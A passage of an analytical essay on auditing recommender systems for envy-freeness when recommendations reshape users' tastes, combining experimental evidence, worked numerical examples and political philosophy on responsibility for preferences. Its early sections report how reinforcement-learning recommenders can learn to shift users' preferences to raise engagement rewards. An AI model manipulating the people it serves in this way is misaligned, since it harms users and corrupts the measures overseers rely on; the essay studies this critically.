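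The system also needs p_0, the user's initial preferences, which it can only infer from the user's reactions. But each song it plays to measure those preferences is also a recommendation, so it changes them. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can correct for this by calculating p_0 from the sequence of songs and the update rule. An auditor who plays Ben's songs to Ana has the same problem. OCEF doesn't correct for it, and nobody knows the update rule for real people.

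The model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that users tire of very similar content, so liking an item can lead to liking it less. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users like change and that their interests never converge. The study observed ordinary use of the app, so it can't show how more repetitive recommendations would have affected these users. Still, it is evidence against convergence in ordinary TikTok use.

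### Why a recommender might gain from changing its users

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the documentaries a service recommends, however many they have seen. They click on only 50% of quiz videos at first, but each quiz recommended raises that rate by 5 percentage points, up to 90%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click will always recommend a documentary, and will average 12 clicks over 20 recommendations. A system that maximises total clicks over the same 20 will recommend quizzes. It does worse on the first two recommendations but averages 16.2 clicks in total.

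The second system gains by making the user easier to satisfy. Its reward is just a count of clicks, so clicks gained by changing what the user likes count the same as clicks gained by finding it. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a path from today's recommendation through the user's preferences to tomorrow's reward. They add that a recommender could similarly gain by making its users more predictable.

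Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, can find strategies of this kind without anyone intending it. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which posts from the opposing side made users more polarized. A simple reinforcement learner rewarded for engagement learned to shift these users' preferences. Because the simulated users were built to be susceptible, the result shows that a recommender can learn to exploit this weakness, but not how common the weakness is among real users.

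A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to change later preferences, but it may change them anyway. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender that always picks the user's current favourite shifts the user's preferences further toward that item. Such systems can also learn to exploit people's immediate reactions. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their recommenders had learned to promote them.

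Engineers can also select for long-term effects when they retrain the system, adjust its settings, and keep the versions that do best for the company over several months. Any versions that happen to make users easier to satisfy are more likely to be kept, even though each version only predicts the next click. Some platforms have also been considering long-term measures of engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues find this ironic, because a system that optimises over months has more opportunities to change its users, in ways that are harder to notice.

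### Experiments on taste for content

In earlier experiments, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people artificially high predicted ratings for certain items and found that this affected the ratings people gave. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. The result is ambiguous evidence about taste, because people may have enjoyed the items more or may only have rated them higher. Carroll and colleagues also note that a recommendation algorithm usually can't choose to display inflated ratings.

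Most bandit algorithms, including OCEF, assume that people's enjoyment of the same content stays constant. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. They recruited people online to read 50 comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. They analysed 316 participants in seven conditions, and the main comparison involves 78 of them, who each read ten comics from every series. Forty read one comic from each series in turn, while 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so their average ratings should have been about the same if enjoyment didn't depend on what people had read before.

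| Series | Rotation minus blocks, on the 9-point scale | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.55 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.29 |

Averaged across all readers, order made a difference for three series and no detectable difference for two. But people who read comics every day preferred the blocks for every series, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while less frequent readers preferred the rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that less frequent readers may still be exploring, or that the two groups tire of a series at different rates.

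The effect is large enough to matter for an envy audit. The scale spans 8 points, so a difference of 0.57 is about 0.07 on the no-envy test's 0-to-1 scale, which is more than the tolerance of 0.05 that Do and colleagues used. An auditor who mixes Ben's stream into Ana's could get a different average from one who plays Ben's stream in a single run.

However, each half of the split has fewer than 25 people per group, and the intervals are too narrow because they treat a person's ten ratings of a series as if they came from ten different people. The whole session also took less than half an hour, so the experiment shows that rewards depend on history but not that the change lasts. A reader who is sick of political cartoons after ten in a row may enjoy them again the next morning.

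In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) looked for longer-lasting changes. They chose 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't particularly know or like electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, the participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. A random half got very varied mixes, and the others got mixes of similar tracks. Four weeks after the recommendations stopped, the participants filled in a final questionnaire about the genre.

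Porcaro and colleagues conclude that the mixes made listeners more open to electronic music, that diversity played a part, and that the change may be long-term. They also found that some listeners lost earlier attachments to the genre, both positive and negative. This study is closer to the case of Ana and pop than the comics experiment is, because it concerns a whole genre and allows time for a passing mood to fade. But both groups received electronic music, so the random assignment can show only the effect of diversity. The effect of getting the recommendations at all has to be judged by comparing listeners before and after, and answering questions about electronic music every week may itself have made them more curious about it.

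Both experiments were far shorter than most people's use of a music or video service. They make it plausible that recommendations change tastes, but give little idea of how much a service changes them over several years.

### Experiments on political attitudes

The largest experiments measure political attitudes rather than tastes for content, and many of their results show no detectable effect. These results apply to an envy audit only by analogy, because an opinion about the minimum wage is different from a taste for videos about it and may be harder to change.

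Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got two from each side. Compared with the balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points.

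Participants' opinions hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect a change of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the comparisons showed no detectable effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. Among moderates, the opening video had a larger effect than the slant of the recommendations, so the videos could persuade people. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme, and their opinions didn't change substantially either. People spent 23 minutes on the site on average, and Liu, Hu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible minority.

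Longer experiments on real platforms have found small effects or none. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* tested moving hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week before the 2024 election. This changed users' feelings toward the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

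*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. Over six months, a browser extension showed 9,386 people either the usual ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side, or support for political violence.

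An effect of 0.03 standard deviations after six months is small. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and everyone could still see the usual ranking on their phones, so the full effect of a different feed could be larger. The comparison suits an envy audit because Ana's and Ben's histories also differ only in what the same service showed them. If tastes were as stable as political hostility seems to be, judging Ana's envy by the preferences that Ben's history would have given her would usually lead to the same verdict as judging it by her actual preferences.

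An experiment on X is a reason not to read too much into the null results from Meta. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of opinions about policy and current events. Among the other 3,760 or so, who had already been using the algorithm, turning it off changed opinions by a statistically insignificant 0.02 standard deviations. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

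Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to users having started to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users would keep seeing these activists after turning the algorithm off. The chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who hadn't. People who had already used the algorithm for years had presumably followed such accounts long before the experiment, and turning it off didn't undo those follows.

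Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they can't exclude differences in personality. Following a new account also may not reflect a new taste. Some users may always have liked such posts but not come across them before, as with the celebrity videos.

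Either way, the experiment suggests that switching the recommender off for a few weeks may not recover a user's earlier preferences. People's opinions showed no sign of going back during seven weeks without the algorithm.

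## How a change in tastes alters the verdict

If a few weeks without the recommender don't bring back a user's earlier tastes, an auditor who arrives late can assess only the changed tastes. A worked example shows how this can flip a verdict. It uses Dean and Morgenstern's published update rule, in which each recommendation pulls a user's tastes toward an item they already like. The users and their numbers are invented, so the example can't show how often verdicts flip on real services.

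### Envy that disappears

The example has two items, A and B, at right angles to each other, and a step size of 0.1. Users m and n both start out valuing A at 0.5 and B at 0.866. Values in the model can be negative, but these stay between 0 and 1, so they can serve as the expected rewards in the no-envy test. The system always shows A to m and B to n. At the start, m envies n by 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366, about seven times the tolerance of 0.05.

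Each showing of A raises the ratio of m's value for A to m's value for B by 10%.

| Showings of A | m's value for A | m's value for B | m's envy of n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.820 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.699 | none |
| 10 | 0.832 | 0.555 | none |

User m no longer envies n after six recommendations. An auditor checking after ten finds that m would lose 0.276 by switching to n's stream. User n doesn't envy m either, since seeing B ten times has raised n's value for B to 0.976. The system passes the audit, although it still sends m the same recommendations as on the first day, when it failed.

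Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use temporary interventions to discover tastes that the recommender has missed. An envy audit would do this for m if it came early enough, but after the sixth showing there is no such taste left to find.

### Envy that appears

The same rule can also create envy. Suppose a user initially values A at 0.866 and B at 0.5. The system misjudges this user and shows them B ten times, which changes the values to 0.555 for A and 0.832 for B. The company then notices its mistake and switches the user to A, while n keeps getting B. The user now envies n by 0.276 under their current preferences, but has no envy under their initial preferences because they valued A more than B.

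So an auditor who goes by current preferences would have passed the system while it was making the mistake, and would fail it just after the mistake was corrected. The failure would be temporary, because four showings of A bring the envy within the tolerance and a fifth removes it. But a company that audits right after a repair could easily conclude that the repair did harm.

### The general result

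Write u^m(π | h) for the utility that m would get from stream π with the tastes that history h has produced, and h^m for m's actual history. A system is envy-free by current preferences, even with no tolerance, if

u^m(π^m | h^m) ≥ u^m(π^n | h^m) for all users m and n.

Any system that brings each user to rank their own stream first therefore passes the audit, almost by definition. Do and colleagues use essentially the same argument to show that a recommender causes no envy if it gives everyone their best stream. The argument depends only on each user ranking their own stream first, so it holds whether the system found the stream the user liked best or got the user to like the stream it had picked.

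In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the second method takes no skill. Suppose a recommender draws one item for each user by lottery, from all the items that the user likes at least slightly, and then repeats it. The user's affinity for that item approaches 1. Their affinity for any other item approaches the inner product of the two items, which is less than 1. Sooner or later everyone ranks their own stream first. With two items at right angles, the number of showings this takes is the first whole number above

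ln(b/a) / ln(1 + η)

where a is the user's starting value for the item they get, b is their starting value for the other one, and η is the step size. For m the formula gives 5.76, hence six showings. A user who started with a value of only 0.1 for A would need 25.

Other common measures of quality have a similar weakness. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) simulated a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved, to keep pushing them that way. It beat a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity when tastes responded to exposure, but did worse when tastes were fixed.

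### Where the result gives out

The result depends on the system actually bringing users round, and there are several reasons why it might fail to.

If m disliked A from the start, with an initial value of −0.2 instead of 0.5, Dean and Morgenstern's rule would push m away from it. After ten showings the value would be −0.47, and m would envy n for as long as the system kept showing A. This result depends heavily on the choice of model, though. Psychologists have long observed a "mere exposure" effect, in which people come to like things simply because they encounter them often. Curmei and colleagues model it by moving the user's tastes a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system shows, liked or not. With a fraction of 0.1, a user who starts at −0.2 prefers A after eight showings, and m, who starts at 0.5, does so after three instead of six.

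Drift may also be slow. With a step size of 0.01, m's envy lasts for 56 showings, and with 0.001 it lasts for 550. If m becomes less impressionable over time, so that the first step is 0.1 and later steps shrink to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, the envy disappears after eight showings.

There is little evidence about which step size is realistic. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the proportions of made-up products, such as a smoke filter, and each extra exposure raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. That is 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.036 that m's value for A gains from the first showing. But when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points, about a seventh as much. People also have few settled opinions about the shape of an imaginary smoke filter, so tastes in music or politics may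 well move more slowly.

Some tastes may hardly move at all. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. The platform gave 2 million of them, chosen at random, randomly selected posts instead of a personalised feed. Over a month, these users saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities. They shared only 20% fewer, because they became 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one. Users who had previously seen few of these posts saw more of them but didn't share more. A survey large enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in political attitudes found none. Using a model fitted to the data, Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16%.

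If m's tastes were that hard to change, m would still envy n after ten recommendations, and probably after a thousand. But Kalra's participants had used the personalised feed before the experiment, so the tastes that stayed stable for a month may be ones the feed had helped to form. That would fit the asymmetry in the experiment on X.

People's tastes may also return to a baseline whatever they watch, an effect that Curmei and colleagues call hedonic adaptation. Suppose m's initial tastes are such a baseline, and exposure pulls m toward A while the baseline pulls m back. If the system shows A forever, m keeps some envy only if the pull back is more than 2.7 times as strong as the pull of exposure. Users can also resist deliberately. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. In the example,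 ignoring every second showing of A would make m's envy last twice as long, but the envy would still disappear.

Boredom has the opposite effect, making a repeated item less attractive. Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and their enjoyment of a painting by about 12 points over three short viewings. If A lost 0.12 through boredom and B kept its value, m's envy would grow from 0.366 to 0.486. Boredom can even produce envy in a system that gives everyone their favourite, if two users tire of their own streams and each comes to prefer the other's. In one of Curmei and colleagues' simulations, users who kept getting the same item liked it more and more, tired of it until they liked almost nothing, and then repeated the cycle. The verdict on such users would depend on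 the day of the audit, though Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings.

### How an audit changes the tastes it measures

An auditor can only learn how m reacts to B by showing it to m, and each showing also changes m's tastes. In the example, one showing of B exactly undoes one showing of A, so m's tastes depend only on how many more times m has seen A than B. After ten showings of A, five showings of B take m from (0.832, 0.555) back to (0.681, 0.732). The envy is then 0.051, just above the tolerance.

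The order of the recommendations matters as much as their number. Suppose an auditor starts from (0.832, 0.555), shows each item ten times and averages m's reactions.

| Order of the twenty recommendations | Average for A | Average for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten A, then ten B | 0.909 | 0.374 |
| Alternating, A first | 0.832 | 0.519 |
| Alternating, B first | 0.806 | 0.555 |
| Ten B, then ten A | 0.659 | 0.709 |

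A wins in the first three orders, by widely different margins, and B wins by 0.05 in the last. All four audits use the same twenty recommendations and leave m with exactly the tastes m started with, so comparing m's tastes before and after wouldn't reveal a problem. A smaller step size doesn't remove the problem if the blocks are longer. With a step size of 0.001 and blocks of about 950 recommendations, the averages are nearly the same as in the table.

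The OCEF algorithm happens to protect against part of this, because it shows users their own stream at least about as often as any single comparison stream. If n's stream is the only comparison, showings of B can never get more than one ahead of showings of A. Several comparison streams that all consist of B can together exceed that limit. Six of them could supply six showings of B for every one of A, which is enough to make the user envious again.

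But OCEF also limits how much reward the user may lose during the audit, and in the example this limit has the opposite effect on m's tastes. If the audit may lower m's average reward by at most 5%, no more than about 15% of the recommendations can be B. The other 85% are A, so m's tastes keep moving toward A, and after a hundred recommendations m's value for B would be below 0.001. The rule that protects m from unwelcome recommendations would thus complete the change in tastes that the recommender began, and the auditor would report "no envy" with very high confidence.

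The confidence intervals assume that a user's rewards from each stream are independent draws with one fixed average, and that assumption fails here. In the example, the expected reward from B depends on everything m has seen before. There is therefore no single average to estimate, and collecting more data only narrows the interval around a number that partly depends on the auditor's own schedule. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses the same mismatch in recommenders themselves, which often treat tastes as fixed while their recommendations are changing those tastes.

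Researchers have studied bandit problems in which rewards change with use. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) concerns arms whose rewards rise the more often the gambler plays them, and it notes that the guarantees of standard methods hold only when each arm's average reward is fixed. Similar work covers "rotting" arms, whose rewards fall with each play. Neither kind quite matches the example, because each arm's reward in those problems depends on how often the gambler has played that arm, whereas an auditor who shows B to m raises the value of B and also lowers the value of A.

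### The present swap and the history swap

Even an auditor who could measure m's tastes without changing them would have to decide what it means for m to get n's recommendations. Do and colleagues describe the audit as a check of whether m would get higher utility "had user m been given the recommendations of user n". This could mean two things. In a present swap, m gets n's recommendations from today on, with m's tastes as they are now. In a history swap, m has received n's recommendations from the start and has the tastes they would have produced.

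With fixed tastes the two swaps give the same answer, so Do and colleagues had no need to separate them. In the example the answers differ. In a present swap, m would give up A, worth 0.832, for B, worth 0.555, and so would not want to swap. In a history swap, m would have seen B ten times, would value it at 0.976, and would have had no reason to want A.

An envy audit tries to measure the present swap. The history swap is closer to Foley's original test, which covered whole lifetimes of consumption. It also captures what seems wrong with m's treatment, which is that m and n wanted the same thing on the first day and only n got it. But nobody can carry out the history swap on m, because m's history has already happened. An auditor could only estimate its effect from other people, such as new users whom the company assigned to different streams at random.

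A user's answer about swapping now may not last, either. Users come to prefer whichever stream they receive after a little time. If the company overrode m's objection and switched m to B, then after five showings m would prefer B and would object to being switched back.

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, draw a similar distinction in timing for algorithms that classify people, such as those that predict who will commit another crime. They call an algorithm envy-free if nobody about to face it would rather belong to another group, and prejudice-free if nobody who has learned its decision would. People in their model adjust their behavior to the algorithm, so the algorithm affects its own data. But their preferences stay the same, so each person can judge both moments by one standard. User m has no single standard, because the two histories lead to different tastes.

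### Comparing satisfaction across two sets of tastes

In the history swap, user m gets 0.832 from A now and would have got 0.976 from B with the other history. The difference of 0.144 does not by itself show that m has lost out, because the first number measures how much someone with one set of tastes likes A, and the second measures how much someone with different tastes likes B. Since m and n started with the same tastes, m with the other history would be just like n. Comparing m's two histories therefore means comparing m's satisfaction with n's, and the no-envy test was attractive largely because it avoided such comparisons.

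*A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) gives an example in which whisky is addictive and a person's preferences today are represented by w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ is the whisky they drank yesterday and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread they have today. More whisky yesterday means a higher number today, but it doesn't follow that yesterday's whisky was good for them. Dividing by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which ranks today's combinations of whisky and bread in the same way for any given w₁, yet more whisky yesterday now means a lower number. Yesterday's whisky is a cause of the person's preferences, and neither formula shows whether they prefer to have drunk it.

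The recommendations that m has already received play the part of yesterday's whisky. The fixed length of 1 in Dean and Morgenstern's model is only a convenience, and other scales represent m's preferences equally well:

| Scale | A, after ten showings of A | B, after ten showings of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes have length 1 | 0.832 | 0.976 |
| Value of A is always 1 | 1 | 4.49 |
| Value of B is always 1 | 1.50 | 1 |

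For each of the two histories, the three scales agree on how to rank A, B and every mixture of them. But the first history leaves m worse off on two of the scales and better off on the third.

Rewards on a real service need not be arbitrary, because an auditor can count likes. But if m would press the like button 98 times in a hundred with one history and 83 times with the other, the difference is a fact about button presses. Treating it as a difference in satisfaction assumes that a press means the same under both sets of tastes. That assumption may often be reasonable for one person, and more so than for two strangers. Broome accepts that people's well-being can be compared, but doubts that preferences alone can provide the comparison. An auditor who wants to compare satisfaction across histories therefore needs some other measure of how well people are doing, and then faces the difficulties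 of an audit for equal satisfaction.

The alternative is to pick one set of preferences and use it to judge both streams:

| Judging preferences | Value of A | Value of B | Does m envy n? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m's initial preferences | 0.500 | 0.866 | yes, by 0.366 |
| m's current preferences | 0.832 | 0.555 | no |
| Those m would have after ten showings of B | 0.217 | 0.976 | yes, by 0.759 |

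Every row compares two streams from a single point of view, which avoids the comparability problem. But the auditor has to choose the row, and the no-envy test doesn't help with that choice.

Government statisticians face the same choice when they measure the cost of living. They want to know how much more money people need this year to be as well off as last year, but people's tastes change in between. *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement* (Martin, 2020) describes two approaches. The first judges both years' prices by a single set of tastes. The second lets tastes change with the year and has to assume that a given level of utility means the same in both. The economists Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell objected in 1972 that the second approach requires an "arbitrary intertemporal weighting of utilities", and statisticians generally aim for the first in official price indexes.

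An audit that holds tastes fixed must still choose which tastes to use. Using American sales data for food and drink, Martin found that the cost of living rose faster when judged by the later year's tastes than by the earlier year's. The average gap was between 0.5 and 2.9 percentage points a year, depending on the type of product, and an index based on intermediate tastes fell roughly in the middle. A similar compromise for m is to average the initial and current values, which gives 0.666 for A and 0.711 for B. The envy is then 0.045, so the system would just pass with a tolerance of 0.05.

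## Judging envy by current preferences

An envy audit judges envy by users' current preferences, and by those preferences m does not envy n. This choice can be defended even if tastes change, but the defense raises a question that political philosophers have long disputed, which is when people are responsible for their own tastes.

### The argument and its premises

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

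1. Ana has to live with her recommendations now, so the preferences that matter are the ones she has now.
2. An auditor can observe her current preferences by playing her songs and recording her reactions. Her earlier preferences are gone, and nobody can observe the ones that other recommendations would have given her.
3. It is paternalistic to set aside what Ana wants in favour of what she used to want or ought to want.
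4. So an auditor should judge her envy by her current preferences.

The point about living with the stream is hard to dispute as advice on what to play Ana next. If she has come to love pop, sending her jazz because she used to prefer it would do her no good. But people also want an audit to reveal whether the service has treated Ana as well as Ben, including when she wanted jazz and got pop. Her current preferences may not be the right ones for judging that history, even though they are the right ones for judging a swap today.

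The point about observation is only partly true. A company that tested Ana's reactions in her first week would have a record of her initial preferences, and an auditor who tests her now may change her tastes in the process. Even where only current preferences can be measured, that makes them convenient to use but doesn't make them relevant. An auditor with no record of earlier preferences can't conclude that they haven't changed.

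Paternalism would be a strong objection to a service that forced jazz on Ana. But an auditor only reaches a verdict, and the company can respond without overriding anybody. It could offer Ana a jazz channel she is free to ignore, or stop misclassifying new users. Clayton (2000) draws a similar distinction in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* when discussing people who regret something about their circumstances without good reason. Forcing them to live by values they reject may well be self-defeating, but one can deny that their regret gives them a valid claim to compensation without coercing anyone.

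The simple argument shows that a service should normally respect Ana's current preferences when it decides what to play her. Its defenders need a further reason why it doesn't matter how she acquired those preferences in order to show that they also determine whether she has a complaint.

### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin offered such a reason in 1981, in his theory of equality of resources. He imagines castaways on a desert island who have to divide everything on it among themselves. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid for what they want. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka describe how the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes the no-envy test, which Dworkin calls the envy test, because everyone had the same budget, as in Varian's trade from equal shares.

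Prices in the auction reflect what others give up when someone takes a share. *Dworkin’s Auction* (2023), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, gives the example of a tiny Manhattan apartment that is equal in value to a large Wyoming ranch because so many other people want the apartment. Dworkin considers people's shares equal even though someone with popular tastes ends up with less and someone with unusual tastes may end up with a lot.

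Parr (2018) notes in *How to Identify Disadvantage* that the usual way to decide who is worse off is to choose a metric and measure everybody by it. The envy test instead compares people's situations using each person's own preferences. Clayton gives the example of somebody who devotes their life to serving others for low pay. By this test, they are no worse off than a well-paid colleague unless they would prefer the colleague's combination of work and income. Different preferences can therefore justify inequalities in what people have.

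Applied to recommenders, this seems to support judging envy by current preferences. Ana gets more pop than Ben. If her taste for pop is really her own, the difference between their streams reflects a difference between them, and she has no more reason to complain than the owner of the apartment.

But Dworkin doesn't always go by what people want now. Suppose two people can insure their houses against earthquakes, and one buys a policy while the other spends the money on a trip. After an earthquake destroys both houses, the traveller would rather have the other's rebuilt house. According to Pomona College, Dworkin doesn't count this against equality because he compares people's resources together with the gambles they chose to take. He calls the traveller's misfortune bad option luck. Brute luck is luck that people had no chance to avoid or insure against, and bad brute luck can entitle them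 to compensation.

Otsuka argues that equality of resources requires removing any envy that remains after luck has affected people's shares, so a person who goes blind and is only partly compensated still has a claim. Dworkin answers that people need only be equally placed with respect to risk beforehand, and Williams defends him. So on Dworkin's view, a person's history can make their present envy irrelevant, and it would be odd if history could never do the same for a present lack of envy. Ana's misclassification looks like brute luck, since she didn't knowingly gamble on it.

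Dworkin's account also leaves unclear which preferences the envy test should use. Arnsperger (1997) argues in *Reformulating Equality of Resources* that economists have misinterpreted the theory, largely because Dworkin was imprecise, and that the nature of these preferences is one of two things that need reformulating. Heath (2004) objects in *Dworkin's auction* that Dworkin wrongly suggests a conceptual connection between envy-freeness and the auction. This objection does not affect an envy audit, which uses the test without an auction.

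### Tastes that people did not choose

Dworkin's argument depends on people being responsible for their own tastes, and the obvious objection is that they don't choose most of them. *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson 1989) points out that "we are responsible for our preferences" can mean several things. If it means that our preferences result entirely from factors within our control, it is always false. If it means that we could change them now, with some effort or sacrifice, society might still owe people at least enough help that they could catch up with others by adapting their preferences.

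A third possibility is that people identify with their preferences. This is closest to Dworkin's view, but Arneson doubts that identifying with a preference rules out compensation. He imagines two badly off tribes that differ only in their religious ceremonies. One uses a psychedelic made from peyote, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of the psychedelic rises sharply, the tribe that uses it can ask for a larger subsidy without becoming any less committed to its religion.

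Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, makes the point with two hobbyists. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. They pass the envy test, because Paul could afford to go fishing as easily as Fred. But Paul hates fishing and can't help it, so Cohen thinks equality requires subsidising his photography.

Cohen would give nothing to Louis, a character of Dworkin's who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as happy as other people, because Louis schooled himself into those tastes. Dworkin refuses Louis too, but on the ground that his share of resources is already fair. According to Cohen, Dworkin's distinction between preferences and resources seems plausible only because it often coincides with the one that really matters, between choice and luck. (Cohen later made an exception for some chosen tastes, those that rest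 on a judgment of value, as Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, reports.)

Dworkin's reply, which Clayton sets out, begins by doubting that responsibility can depend so heavily on choice. Louis chose to cultivate his taste, but he did so because of a deeper conviction that he didn't choose. If people were responsible only for choices that didn't rest on anything unchosen, they would be responsible for nothing.

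Dworkin's main reply is that the origin of a taste doesn't matter. People normally endorse their tastes because of what they believe about how to live. It would be bizarre, he thinks, for somebody to ask for compensation for the bad luck of finding Mozart more interesting than hip-hop. (He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have.)

Clayton turns this into a test he calls the first person test. People can claim to be worse off than someone else only by a standard they use to judge their own lives. In Clayton's example, Michael has the same circumstances as David and, like him, wants to play football. By pure luck, Michael acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more to satisfy, and his welfare falls. But he welcomes the change and considers his life more successful than David's. Treating him as disadvantaged would mean compensating him for what he regards as good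 fortune.

This is probably the strongest defence of current preferences, but Michael came to like cricket by luck, whereas Ana came to like pop because of the system the auditor is checking.

### Who answers for a taste the recommender cultivated

Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen are mostly concerned with people whose tastes leave them less satisfied than others, and with who should pay to make up the difference. A recommender tends to change tastes in the opposite direction, making users content with what it already gives them. Nobody has to pay for Ana's taste for pop, so the dispute is over whether the company can cite that taste as proof that she has no complaint.

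By Cohen's standard, Ana is probably not responsible for her new taste. Cohen stresses that Louis had a choice and that nobody instilled his taste by a process that bypassed his will. Ana chose to press play, but choosing a song is different from choosing to become someone who likes such songs. Cohen makes the same point about work, where people choose a career but don't always choose their preference for it. If the service had warned Ana that its playlists would reshape her taste and she had kept listening, she would bear more of the responsibility.

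Cohen also considers a free, harmless therapy that would rid people of an expensive taste. He thinks people who accept the therapy should get it, even if they are reluctant to lose the taste. A recommender that plays pop to a jazz lover until she prefers pop has a similar effect, but without giving her the choice.

Dworkin's standard does not let the company use Ana's new taste to justify her stream, even if she identifies with that taste completely, which would otherwise favor the company. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Dworkin describes people who form their ambitions "against some presumed initial equality of economic power". His castaways start with equal clamshells, and their different tastes justify different shares only because of that equal start. Ana acquired her taste for pop when the system was already giving her a stream she liked less than Ben's. Dworkin also has a principle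 of authenticity, which concerns the conditions in which people form their convictions.

Scarcity also matters. The castaways have to accept the consequences of their tastes because whatever one takes, the others can't have. Ana could have had Ben's stream without taking any songs from him, so holding her responsible for her taste protects no other listener and mainly benefits the company.

None of this shows that Ana has lost anything that matters. Cohen counts a shortage of resources as a disadvantage even when the person is happy. Egalitarians would give Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens, a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is. By the same reasoning, a contented user has a complaint if the recommender withheld something whose value doesn't depend on the user liking it. Such a thing is easy to name when the recommendations are for jobs, but hard to name in Ana's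 case, because she hears as much music as Ben does and enjoys it.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it by adjusting to the options available. Jon Elster's example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If another animal eats them, the fox won't envy it. Elster asks why justice should depend on satisfying people's wants if a lack of options produced those wants.

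Elster distinguishes this kind of adjustment, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately trying to want what one can have. He also distinguishes it from learning. Someone who has tried two ways of life and prefers one won't change their mind just because both are available, whereas the fox might well want the grapes again if they came within reach.

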